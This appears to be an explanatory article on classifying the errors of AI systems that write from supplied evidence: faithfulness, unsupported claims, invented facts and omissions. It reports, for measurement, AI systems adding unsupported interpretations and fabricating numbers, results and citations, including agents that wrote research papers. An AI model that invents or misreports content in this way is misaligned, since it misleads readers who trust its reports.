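# Classifying the errors of systems that write from supplied evidence

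## Generating text from supplied evidence

Many AI systems write text from material supplied by a person or another program, such as a news article to summarise, a table to put into words, or the log files of an experiment. Readers take the result as a report of that material, and often it is. But a summary may also include a date that appears nowhere in the article, or attach a real figure to the wrong quantity, and the faulty sentence reads as smoothly as the rest. Researchers have tried for some years to sort and count such errors. Inconsistent terminology has made this harder, as the most common word for the errors, "hallucination", has changed its meaning several times since 2019.

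### The systems

An abstractive summariser writes a shorter version of a document in new words, whereas older programs copied out its most important sentences. Much of the early research on errors comes from abstractive summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied systems that compress a BBC article into a single sentence, partly because annotators can check one sentence more easily than a paragraph.

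Data-to-text systems write from tables, graphs or database records. According to *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026), older systems worked in stages, with separate components for choosing the content, planning the sentences and finding the words. A language model does all of this at once, and it can misread the table. *FreshTab* (2025), a benchmark built from recent tables, records a model's statement that the film *Bird* won the most awards of all the films at a festival in Sudbury, although the table listed only that film's awards.

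Question answering over retrieved documents is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search step picks out passages that seem relevant, and a language model then writes an answer from them.

The newest group consists of agents that run experiments and write up their own results. Their evidence is the code, logs and result files left by the run. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* how much this differs from the older tasks. A RAG system works from a few passages written for people, whereas an agent's files may hold thousands of machine-written entries, many of which give the same value for different quantities. Readers of the agent's paper often never open those files.

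### What the model adds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities depend on the input text, which includes the instructions, the supplied material and the output so far, and on the model's weights, the numerical settings fixed during training. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey, separates information in the weights from information in the prompt, and treats retrieved text as a further type. The finished sentence does not show where its content came from. For example, a year in a summary may come from the article being summarized or from some other page in the training data.

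The supplied text and a model's memory can disagree, and models don't consistently follow either one. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on prompts that state a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital. On average, the models gave the memorised capital about 30% of the time. Larger models tended to do so more often, and rewording the question could shift a model's preference by tens of percentage points. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) took questions that two models answered correctly unaided and added a wrong context. Although the models were free to use their own knowledge, they then gave the right answer only 8% and 12% of the time.

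Such tests use planted falsehoods, which makes conflict between memory and context look more common than it is. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that such conflict is rare in text retrieved by real searches, and that models follow this text more readily than synthetic datasets suggest. Models still ignore it at times. Correct evidence in the prompt therefore makes a correct sentence more likely but does not guarantee one.

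### Evidence, claims and spans

*Evidence* is the material supplied to the system, or the material designated as the standard for checking its text. These are usually the same. In some question-answering benchmarks, however, the model answers from memory, and the evidence is a short reference answer that researchers use to check the model's answer but never give to the model.

A *claim* is the smallest statement in the output that a reader can check on its own. One sentence often contains several. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an invented example of an article in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses the analysts' forecast of $2.3 billion. In a summary of the article, the company exceeds expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. The revenue claim is right but the claim about expectations is wrong, and a single verdict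 on the sentence would hide that difference. Liu and colleagues add that anyone who splits a text into claims must keep the degree of certainty, because "X is likely true" is not the same claim as "X is true".

A *span* is the exact run of words that an annotator marks as wrong. In the summary of the company's results, it might be the word "exceeded". The number of spans can differ from the number of claims, because a span is a piece of the text and a claim is part of what the text means.

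### Faithful and factual

A claim is *faithful* if the evidence establishes it and *factual* if it is true of the world. It can be either without being the other. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) adopted much the same distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, after noting that some earlier authors had used "factual" to mean agreement with the source, which makes the two words synonyms.

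The two properties vary independently, and real or published examples fill all four combinations.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", from an article about his selection | Advice to add glue to pizza sauce, from a joke in a forum thread |
| **Unfaithful** | "2016" as the year of that election, from the same article, which does not give the year | "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", again from that article; no such MP exists |

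The three election examples come from the outputs that Maynez and colleagues examined. The glue example comes from a search engine. Pham and Tran recount that in May 2024 it also advised users to eat one rock a day, this time based on a satirical article. Both answers matched the retrieved pages, so a check against those pages would have passed them. The fault lay in what the system retrieved and relied on.

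A true claim can also be unfaithful because it contradicts the evidence. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, imagine a passage in which water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless would be true but would contradict the passage. In a similar case from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001, but the model answers 1998, the true year.

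In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalize the distinction between faithfulness and factual correctness. Let E be the evidence and c a claim, and let E ⊨ c mean that E sufficiently supports c. An answer is unfaithful if it contains at least one claim c for which E ⊨ c does not hold. It is factually incorrect, by their definition, if it contains a claim that conflicts with E or a specific claim (such as a name, date or number) that is false. The test for factual correctness still uses the evidence because the reference answers in their benchmarks are supposed to be correct. If the reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "Paris, which lies on the Seine", the reply is factually correct but unfaithful.

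Whether it is a fault to add true information that is not in the source depends on the task, and researchers disagree about it even for summaries. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check summaries of 500 articles. In 73% to 79% of the summaries from each of four systems, all three annotators marked at least one word as unfaithful. The same was true of 77% of the model summaries, which were the BBC journalists' own opening sentences, because journalists routinely put background there that the rest of the article does not repeat. Maynez and colleagues concluded that additions are acceptable if they are factual and improve the summary. However, they also found that more than 90% of the material that the systems had added from outside the article was erroneous. That figure is from 2020, and the systems were far weaker than current ones. Whatever the error rate, a reader who has only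 the source cannot tell a true addition from a false one, an objection that Ji and colleagues report.

### Established, contradicted, left open

"Unfaithful" covers two situations that call for different responses. Evidence can stand in three relations to a claim:

- It **establishes** the claim (E ⊨ c). This includes paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the evidence, as well as statements it contains word for word.
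- It **contradicts** the claim (E ⊨ ¬c), as the passage about the smell of water contradicts "water is odourless".
- It **leaves the claim open**, and neither establishes nor contradicts it. The article on Zac Goldsmith leaves the year of the election open.

An editor can correct a claim that the evidence contradicts by using that evidence alone. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the editor has to delete it or look for other evidence. Such a claim is an *unsupported claim* in the strict sense, though many authors also use "unsupported" for claims that the evidence contradicts. Narrower categories, such as an invented fact or a distorted paraphrase, build on these relations between claims and evidence.

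The scheme assumes that the evidence is consistent, but retrieved evidence often is not. Pham and Tran cite a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs. If one page establishes a claim and another contradicts it, the label depends on which page takes precedence. Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to state, for every evaluation, both the standard of truth and a "conflict policy", a rule for which source prevails.

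### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Older papers and many recent ones use a different pair of terms, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination. According to Liu and colleagues, "hallucination" entered research on neural machine translation around 2019 as a name for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues applied the word to any span of a summary that the document does not support. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from outside.

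Two years later, Ji and colleagues gave the terms the wording that became standard. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, while extrinsic output is neither confirmed nor refuted by it. As an example of intrinsic output, they give a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source gives 2019. The new wording moves some errors from one class to the other. A summary in the 2020 study called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues classed the error as intrinsic because the article mentioned both Khan and the office of mayor, but they noted only that the article did not confirm the claim. Under the 2022 wording, a claim that the article merely fails to confirm is extrinsic.

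Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, then redefined the terms by what the model had access to. Extrinsic hallucination became inconsistency with the training data, and intrinsic hallucination became inconsistency with the input, whether the output contradicts the input or lacks support in it. Neither definition depends on whether the output is true. For example, if a model with training data up to September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination under this definition. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that differences in scores across these benchmarks partly reflect differences in definitions. A reported rate of "extrinsic hallucination" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

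### A constructed example

A short passage about a fictitious medical trial can illustrate most of the distinctions. Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood-pressure reading, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A placebo is a dummy treatment.

> Among 240 adults followed for 12 weeks, average systolic pressure fell by 6 mmHg on the drug and by 2 mmHg on placebo. The trial ended in March 2024. The authors say the drug may help patients with mild hypertension.

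Suppose that a system has to summarise this passage, and that its outputs include these five sentences:

| Name | Output sentence | Nearest words in the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped number | Average systolic pressure fell by 2 mmHg on the drug. | "by 6 mmHg on the drug and by 2 mmHg on placebo" |
| Wrong year | The trial ended in March 2023. | "The trial ended in March 2024" |
| Stronger conclusion | The drug helps patients with hypertension. | "the drug may help patients with mild hypertension" |
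| Invented funder | The Norwood Heart Fund paid for the trial. | none |
| Subtraction | Average systolic pressure fell by 4 mmHg more on the drug than on placebo. | "by 6 mmHg on the drug and by 2 mmHg on placebo" |

Because the trial never took place, the five sentences can only be checked against the passage. The subtraction is valid, since 6 minus 2 is 4, but the passage doesn't contain a 4. It does contain the 2 used in the swapped number. A program that only searched the passage for each figure would therefore reject the valid subtraction and accept the sentence with the swapped number.

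## Sorting an error into a category

A single mistake can belong to several categories that lists of errors often treat as separate, such as "wrong number", "unsupported claim" and "bad paraphrase". The swapped number in the constructed example, which credits the drug with the placebo's fall of 2 mmHg, belongs to all three because the figure is wrong, the passage doesn't support the sentence, and the sentence is a faulty rewording of an identifiable line.

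The labels overlap because they describe different aspects of an error. "Number" describes the kind of content, "unsupported" describes the claim's relation to the evidence, and "paraphrase" describes what the system did to a passage. Every error has all three aspects, so a list that mixes them makes annotators choose between correct labels. Two annotators may then choose different labels while agreeing completely about the text. Published schemes differ largely in which aspect they put first.

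### Schemes from before 2025

Much of the early work comes from machine translation, where the output has to carry over everything in the input. Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, compared 15 published schemes, ten of them for translation, and found almost complete agreement on three top-level categories. An omission is input content that the output should contain but doesn't, and the repair is to insert it. An addition is output content with no counterpart in the input, and the repair is to delete it. A substitution is output content that misrepresents something in the input, and the repair is to replace it.

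Some labels can apply to any of these categories. For example, a number or a name can be missing, made up or wrong. Huidrom and Belz therefore moved such labels out of the hierarchy into separate dimensions, which they call "orthogonal". One dimension records whether the error concerns a name, a number, a negation or something else, and another records its severity. They reduced a combined list of 40 categories to 15 by making this change and merging near-duplicates. They published the result without testing it with annotators.

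In 2020, Thomson and Reiter proposed a scheme for data-to-text systems with six categories: incorrect number, incorrect named entity, incorrect word, context error, not checkable and other. Most of these describe the faulty content, but "not checkable" describes how the content relates to the evidence. "Incorrect number" also doesn't specify the operation, such as omission or addition, and Huidrom and Belz list it under both.

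Pagnoni and colleagues sorted errors in summaries by semantic role, the job that the faulty words do in the sentence. Their 2021 benchmark, FRANK, has labels for a wrong predicate (what happened), a wrong entity (who or what took part) and a wrong circumstance (when, where or how). Other labels cover pronouns that point to the wrong thing and false links between statements. FRANK also has an "out of article" label for content from elsewhere, so its list of content types again includes a relation to the evidence.

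In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tried to translate FRANK and three other datasets into a single grid that separates intrinsic errors (misused source material) from extrinsic ones (added material), and noun phrases from predicates. This was difficult because some error types fit more than one cell. They assigned FRANK's entity errors to "extrinsic noun phrase", but on inspection found that an entity error could also be intrinsic. An "out of article" error could be either a noun phrase or a predicate.

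Two of the datasets, FRANK and the one by Maynez and colleagues, covered the same BBC summaries. After translation, their error profiles still looked "dramatically different", mainly in the shares of extrinsic noun phrases and intrinsic predicates. Tang and colleagues attribute this largely to unclear boundaries between categories. But part of the difference may arise before errors are categorized, because they also found 98 summaries that one dataset marked as consistent with the article and the other as inconsistent.

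In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) used retrieved web pages as evidence. They define a hallucination as a factual error or an unverified statement, and distinguish six types. Three are for statements that contradict the pages, where the error may be in an entity, a relation or the whole sentence. The other three are statements about invented entities, subjective statements and unverifiable statements. Annotators follow a decision tree, and judge the size of the faulty unit only after finding a contradiction. The entity category is broad and includes dates, such as a birth date of 12 June instead of 24 June for the footballer Lionel Messi. The scheme does not cover errors of numerical reasoning.

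### Schemes from 2025 and 2026

More recent schemes cover more tasks or divide errors more finely. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines eleven types of error for tasks from summarisation to story writing. Three concern the supplied material: contradiction with the input, baseless information and omission. Baseless information is an error only if the task requires the system to keep to the input, and omission only if the task requires full coverage. The other eight cover ignored instructions, incoherent output and false statements about the world.

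*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in summaries of financial texts into ten types. Several of these, such as reversing a negation, dropping a qualifier or widening a narrow claim, would count as substitutions in a coarser scheme. Another type is merging, as when a bank expanded its equities desk in London and opened a fixed-income business in Frankfurt, but the summary places both activities in both cities. A language model assigns each faulty claim to one type, but the definitions overlap, since "numerical error" includes incorrect dates and "temporal confusion" includes wrongly dated events.

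*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in answers to questions about US company filings into thirteen types in four groups. One type, "hallucination", covers fabricated content that contradicts the evidence or is absent from it, with subtypes for numbers and categories, attributes of an entity, comparisons, and trends. Other types cover rounding, units, time periods and faulty calculation, so a wrong figure could fit at least five categories. The scheme also includes retrieval failures, such as a search step that never finds the relevant page. These are causes of errors, so they add a fourth scale.

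Two schemes can use the same words for different errors. In Jiang and colleagues' scheme, "Contradicts Evidence" means that an answer contradicts itself. Xu and colleagues call this "contradiction within output content" and separate it from contradiction with the input. Matching the schemes by name would therefore wrongly pair "Contradicts Evidence" with contradiction with the input.

The table below applies the published definitions to two sentences from the constructed example, one with the wrong year (March 2023 instead of March 2024) and one with an invented funder (the Norwood Heart Fund). The passage about the trial is used in place of the evidence that each scheme normally uses.

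| Scheme | Main basis of division | Wrong year | Invented funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huidrom and Belz | Repair needed | Substitution, numerical | Addition, named entity |
| Thomson and Reiter | Mostly content | Incorrect number | Not checkable |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Role in the sentence | Circumstance | Out of article |
| Mishra and colleagues | Relation to the evidence, then size of the faulty unit | Entity | Invented, or unverifiable if such a fund exists |
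| Xu and colleagues | Relation to the instruction, the input or the world | Contradiction with input | Baseless information |
| Pawar and colleagues | Content and operation | Numerical error or temporal confusion | Detail fabrication |
| Jiang and colleagues | Cause, then content | Time mismatch or numeric hallucination | Entity-attribute hallucination |

### A decision procedure

An annotator can avoid most of these overlaps by answering the questions separately and in a fixed order.

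1. Isolate the claim. Split the sentence until each part can be right or wrong on its own, and keep words such as "may".
2. Find the closest passage, the one that the claim appears to restate. If there is none, record that.
3. Test whether the evidence as a whole establishes the claim, by whatever standard of support the audit has set. If it does, stop, because there is no error.
4. Name the relation. The evidence either contradicts the claim or leaves it open.
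5. Name the content at fault, such as a number, a date, a name, the degree of certainty, the scope or a causal link.
6. Grade the severity for the people who will use the text.

The second, fourth and fifth steps place the error on the scales of operation, relation and content. Common combinations of positions on these scales have short labels. An invented fact, for example, is a specific detail that the evidence does not settle and that comes from no passage. A distorted paraphrase comes from an identifiable passage but changes its certainty, scope or relations. "Unsupported claim" covers claims that the evidence does not settle and that fit no narrower label.

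For the constructed example, the procedure gives these results:

| Sentence | Closest passage | Relation | Content at fault | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped number | The two average falls | Contradicted | Number | Misattributed number |
| Wrong year | The end date | Contradicted | Date | Wrong date |
| Stronger conclusion | The authors' comment | Left open | Certainty and scope | Distorted paraphrase |
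| Invented funder | None | Left open | Organisation | Invented fact |
| Subtraction | The two average falls | Established | None | No error |

The table has no column for severity because severity depends on the reader. A doctor might worry most about the stronger conclusion, while someone checking for conflicts of interest would worry about the funder. Pawar and colleagues give one severity grade to the whole summary. If a summary has several errors, a single grade doesn't show which were serious, so it is better to grade each claim.

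### Order and double labels

Suppose that an annotator has only three labels, "number or date", "paraphrase" and "unsupported", and must use the first one that fits. "Unsupported" here has its broad sense, which includes contradicted claims. The four errors in the example then produce different counts depending on the order of the questions:

| Order of the questions | Number or date | Paraphrase | Unsupported |
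|---|---|---|---|
| Number or date, paraphrase, unsupported | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase, number or date, unsupported | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Unsupported, then either of the others | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The errors are the same in every row, but a team that used the first order might build a number checker, while a team that used the second might conclude that numbers were not a problem.

The order also affects whether an annotator records an error at all. An annotator who starts by looking for unfamiliar numbers may mark the valid subtraction as wrong, but one who first checks whether the evidence supports the result will accept it.

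One error can have labels on different scales, such as "contradicted" and "number". Two labels on the same scale are justified if correcting one fault would leave the other in place. The stronger conclusion, for example, is one faulty claim with two content labels. Changing "helps" to "may help" restores the uncertainty, but the sentence still covers all patients with hypertension, while the passage mentions only mild hypertension. Audits that allow two labels on the same scale need to report the number of claims as well as the number of labels, because the shares of the labels can add up to more than 100% of the claims.

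Jiang and colleagues allow several labels for each answer. In one of their examples, a model finds the right percentages, 70% for 2022 and 65% for 2023, but swaps the years and also gives contradictory accounts of the trend. They class this as both a time error and a false comparison, which is reasonable because the statements about the trend need to be corrected separately. Three language models judge each answer, and the final record includes every error type that at least one of them assigns. This helps with diagnosis, but a borderline error can be counted under several types if the judges disagree about it.

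### Wins and nominations

Annotators can easily misjudge how an output relates to its source when the output replaces one quantity with another. Suppose a source lists 30 Grammy nominations for the blues musician B.B. King, and the output describes him as a 15-time winner. Both can be true, but an annotator might well call this a contradiction because the figures differ and concern the same person and awards.

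The claim is that King won 15 Grammys, and the closest passage is the one about his 30 nominations. That passage neither establishes nor contradicts the claim, because someone with 30 nominations could have won 15 times, or never. Unless the source gives his wins elsewhere, "15" is an invented fact in the sense used here. The error would be a contradiction if the output had given him 15 nominations, or if the source had given a different number of wins.

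It could still be called a contradiction, because the model may have been restating the line about nominations and changed both the figure and the noun. Huidrom and Belz would call this a substitution, and the repair would be to write "30-time nominee". However, a substitution is an operation, and a bad restatement can still produce a claim that the evidence neither confirms nor rules out, as the stronger conclusion does. An annotator also cannot directly know what a model was restating.

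Whether a figure contradicts the evidence or is absent from it matters in some schemes but not in others. Xu and colleagues would label the first case "contradiction with input" and the second "baseless information". Jiang and colleagues would label either one a numeric hallucination, because that subtype covers both. The distinction also matters to an editor, who would search the source in vain for the correct number of wins if the error were labelled a contradiction. Whether King really won 15 Grammys is a question of factuality and would not change the label.

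### Omissions

The procedure begins with a claim in the output, so it cannot find content that the output lacks. Suppose that a summary of the trial consists of one sentence: "Average systolic pressure fell by 6 mmHg on the drug." The passage establishes this claim, and the summary passes. But a reader who doesn't know that pressure also fell by 2 mmHg on the placebo will probably credit the drug with the whole fall. (A dropped qualifier such as "may" is easier to catch, because it changes a claim that is still there.)

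To find omissions, an annotator has to start from the evidence, list what the output should include and check for each item. Huidrom and Belz mark an omission as an empty span roughly where the missing content would have been. Deciding what belongs on the list is the harder part. If the task is to put every entry of a small table into words, the list consists of the table's entries. But a summary has to leave things out, and careful readers may disagree about which facts are essential.

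Researchers treat missing content differently, which affects any comparison of their error totals. Tang and colleagues counted a summary as factually consistent if its only faults, as labelled in one of their source datasets, were omissions, additions or repetitions. Pawar and colleagues give their judge a list of the key facts in the source, which could help it find omissions, but the only omissions covered by their ten error types are omitted qualifiers. Jiang and colleagues handle missing content mainly through a separate grade. An answer is "partial" if it lacks key information but is factually sound, and "incorrect" if it contains factual errors or contradictions.

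Those grades suggest that omissions can be the more common fault. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5, with web search, 2,500 questions and the relevant section of a filing for each. They graded 1,036 answers as partial and 384 as incorrect. An audit that checked only the claims in the answers would have missed the main weakness of the partial ones. The questions were analytical and had a list of expected points, so the ratio may not hold for ordinary summaries. An audit of claims should state that it excludes omissions, or count them separately using a list drawn up in advance.

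### Fine and coarse schemes

A fine scheme preserves more information than a coarse one. An analyst can merge fine categories later, whereas splitting a coarse category means reading the texts again. But merging works only if each fine category fits entirely within one coarse category. For example, FRANK's entity errors can be intrinsic or extrinsic, so an analyst can't reliably convert their total into a count of either type.

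Fine categories are also harder to apply. Mishra and colleagues' annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 60.3% on the exact type. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap in a model they trained to detect and classify errors. On 2,248 texts, half of them without errors, the model was right 89.10% of the time about whether a text contained an error and 83.05% of the time about the type. It often confused similar types, such as contradiction with the input and contradiction within the output. A version trained only to give a yes-or-no verdict did better on several outside test sets.

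The gap of six percentage points probably understates the difficulty. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to insert errors of a chosen type into correct texts. Annotators then checked the candidates for the test set against the type definition and other criteria, and only 66.37% passed. The researchers edited or discarded the rest, so the final test contains relatively clear examples, while errors in ordinary output go through no such selection.

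Several short scales are a reasonable compromise. With two faulty relations (contradicted or left open), two operations (restated or added) and six kinds of content, an annotator never chooses among more than six options, yet the answers can distinguish up to 24 combinations. An annotator who is unsure whether "March 2023" is a number or a date can still record that the evidence contradicts it. Huidrom and Belz also separate the dimensions, but they did not test this, so it is unclear how much agreement between annotators would improve. Finer subtypes are worth the extra work if they lead to different repairs. A figure copied from the wrong row and one produced by faulty arithmetic are both wrong numbers, but a check that catches one may miss the other.

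## Unsupported claims and invented facts

An annotator needs a standard of support to call a claim unsupported. Some claims repeat the evidence word for word, others are guesses that the evidence merely allows, and many fall in between. Published guidelines differ on how much support a claim needs and on how to treat true additions from outside the evidence.

### The standard of support

By one test, the evidence doesn't establish a claim if the claim could be false even when everything in the evidence is true. Applying this test always takes some background knowledge. Even turning "12 weeks" into "84 days" requires knowing that a week has seven days. Let K be the background knowledge that a reader may use. The evidence E then supports a claim c if E and K together establish it, written E ∪ K ⊨ c. Disagreements about whether a claim is supported are largely about what K may contain.

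The passage about the fictitious drug trial allows claims at every distance from its wording:

| Claim | Type of step | What the reader has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The trial ended in March 2024. | Verbatim | Nothing |
| Follow-up lasted 84 days. | Conversion | A week has seven days |
| Average systolic pressure fell by 4 mmHg more on the drug than on placebo. | Arithmetic | Subtraction |
| The researchers measured blood pressure more than once. | Everyday inference | Nobody can find a fall from one measurement |
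| The participants did not know which treatment they were taking. | Specialist inference | Placebo trials usually conceal the treatment |
| The drug will prevent strokes. | Speculation | High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, and the drug's effect is large and lasting enough to matter |

The first four claims pass the test. The fifth is probably true, but "usually" allows exceptions. The sixth depends on an assumption about the drug that the passage doesn't support.

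There is little dispute about claims derived from the evidence by arithmetic. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) expects models to calculate the length of a lease from its start and end dates, and to add up rents across many leases. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2026) accepts any claim that the evidence contains or logically implies.

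Inferences that rely on everyday or specialist knowledge are more contentious. Bao and colleagues describe a source that gives the price of "Tesla's Model S" and a summary that names Tesla as the manufacturer. They class this as a hallucination because the reader needs common sense to know that Tesla is a company and not a person, but they consider it harmless. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study of how well models assess cancer research papers, allows specialist knowledge. For example, it classes as "paper-supported" an added warning that genetic material can degrade in preserved tissue, which combines details from a paper with knowledge of laboratory methods.

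Annotators can also apply the same guideline unevenly. In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, the source names the directors and writers of *Finding Dory*, and the summary calls it a film. The annotators accepted this as a reasonable inference. In another example, the source gives 77,984 confirmed cases by 22 February 2020, in all provinces of China and in other countries, and the summary calls them cases of a disease. The annotators labelled this an unwanted hallucination because a reader could not infer it with certainty. Yet the second inference seems at least as safe as the first, and it is correct, since the cases were Covid-19. An audit can reduce such inconsistencies by listing accepted and rejected inferences in its guidelines.

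An addition usually concerns something the evidence leaves open, but it contradicts evidence that is presented as a full list or definition. For example, Miyai and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite a paper on animating groups of people. The original method penalizes characters that stand too close together, and the agent's version added a second penalty for characters that stand too far apart. The evaluation treated this as an error because the original formula has no such term.

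### True additions

On the strict view, every addition is an error, even a true one, because a reader cannot verify it from the source. Checking it elsewhere takes time and may not settle whether it is true. Bao and colleagues found that models summarizing short passages often added information that was difficult to verify even with outside sources.

The lenient view is that a useful addition shouldn't count against a system. Bao and colleagues point out that users often value the knowledge and reasoning that models contribute. They therefore label a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would find it acceptable. They use "questionable" for cases where reasonable people may disagree, such as saying a train was almost three hours late when it was 2 hours 45 minutes late. They label all other hallucinations "unwanted".

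This choice can change which model looks best. The table gives the share of summaries with at least one hallucination for three of the ten models that Bao and colleagues compared, with each model's rank in brackets:

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |

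Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell in the ranking largely because 21.3% of its summaries had nothing worse than a benign addition. The change at the top is less meaningful, because each model had at most 66 summaries and the two GPT models differ by about two summaries in the last column. All the rates are high because the researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

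The extra labels also made the annotators less consistent. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.748 for summaries that were either clean or clearly unwanted, but 0.58 when the labels were grouped into acceptable, questionable and unwanted.

Miyai and colleagues are more lenient still. They call a claim "neutral" if it is absent from the original paper but is a reasonable general statement or supplementary detail that does not contradict it. Their instructions state that a neutral claim is not an error. The "benign" label is stricter because it requires an addition to be well founded, not just reasonable and consistent with the paper. If an agent wrote that training a model took twelve hours, and the original paper gave no training time, the claim could pass as neutral even if training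 actually took forty.

The strict count is a more useful starting point because an analyst can later subtract the additions that proved true. If the audit never recorded those additions, the analyst would have to read the outputs again to recover the strict count. Recording separately whether each addition is true, false or unchecked helps keep plausible claims from being mistaken for true ones.

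### Added interpretation

A model can also add a reason, a purpose or a conclusion that is not in the source, without introducing a new name or number. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) found in *The GDN-CC Dataset* that this was the most common fault when language models rewrote contributions to the Grand Débat National, a French public consultation of 2019.

Citizens had answered open questions about subjects such as taxation and the environment, sometimes in just a few words. Four models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1, had to turn each point in these answers into a clear statement that made sense on its own. The prompt included an instruction not to add information that the text did not express. Graduate students in political science then corrected the statements.

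One citizen wrote only that the state should tax owners of vehicles with large engines. The model added that this would encourage people to choose less polluting vehicles. Another citizen asked for subsidies to sterilise stray cats, and the model added that the aim was to protect animals better. Both additions are plausible, but the first citizen may have been more interested in fairness or in raising money. Anyone who used the rewritten texts to study why people supported a policy would be counting some reasons that the model had added.

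In the last phase of the annotation, the students had to work from a model's first version, even if it was poor. They corrected 26.7% of these versions. Lequeu and colleagues then examined 100 corrected versions, 25 from each model, and classed 72% of the errors as "over-analysis", which they define as analysis or a conclusion absent from the original text. Another 13% were wording errors, 12% were misunderstandings or important omissions, and 3% were details that the annotators removed as unimportant or as belonging to another point.

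The 72% is a share of the errors, so estimating how many of all the rewrites contained over-analysis means multiplying it by the correction rate. The result is about 19%, if the 100 examples were typical. Lequeu and colleagues give 19% as the rate for GPT-4.1, but their figures for that model alone (20.3% corrected, with over-analysis in 76% of the errors) imply about 15%.

The lengths of the texts suggest that the models padded short contributions. The original texts averaged 143 characters where the rewrite needed correction and 203 where it didn't, but the models' rewrites averaged 178 in both groups. Correction shortened the faulty rewrites to an average of 120 characters. In 331 of 828 cases, the model's version already contained the whole final text, so the annotators only had to delete words.

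Training on examples worked much better than the instruction not to add anything. Lequeu and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2-9B, on the corrected rewrites and checked 100 of its outputs by hand. Only 2% contained over-analysis. Misunderstandings were now the most common fault, at 12%, mostly because the model oversimplified a point.

Here, an added purpose or conclusion counts as an unsupported claim but not an invented fact. An audit program that searches for names and figures missing from the source would not flag the sentence about large engines, so an annotator has to separate the proposal from the reason and check each one.

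### Invented people, events, figures and citations

Specific details such as names, figures and citations make a text look well researched, and a system that has to write at length from little material has many opportunities to invent them.

Miyai and colleagues gave AI agents an overview of each of 51 recent research papers, averaging 463 words, along with the paper's tables, figures, reference list and, where available, code. The agents had to write the whole paper from this material. A language model then split the result into claims and compared them with the original, and a second model rechecked the apparent contradictions. The evidence in this test is therefore the original paper, which the agents never saw in full.

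The published hallucination counts cover only major contradictions, such as wrong numbers, fabricated results and incorrect descriptions of methods. Papers by OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 averaged 3.0, compared with 10.4 for Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the flagged claims by hand and confirmed 96% of them, but they did not measure how many errors the procedure missed. Invented details that do not contradict the original would count as neutral, so the totals may understate how much the agents invented.

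More detailed material reduced the number of errors. On a subset of 12 papers, Miyai and colleagues replaced the short overviews with longer ones averaging 1,492 words. The average number of major contradictions fell from 9.8 to 2.3 for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and from 8.8 to 5.8 with the older Sonnet 4. The agents had evidently made some of the errors by filling gaps in the material.

Invented citations are easier to count than most invented facts because a program can compare each citation with the supplied reference list. Miyai and colleagues found that papers written by Claude Code with Sonnet 4 contained an average of 3.5 citations that were not on the list, compared with 0.2 with Sonnet 4.6 and none for Codex. An automatic check is worthwhile because expert reviewers can overlook such citations, but it doesn't show whether a listed paper supports the sentence that cites it.

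### Questions about things that do not exist

Invention is harder to measure in ordinary text because someone has to search the evidence for every detail before calling it invented. Roig avoids this problem with RIKER, a test that starts from the facts instead of the documents. A program fills a database with made-up people, properties and contracts, then uses templates to turn the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the database holds every fact in the documents, a program can also score the answers.

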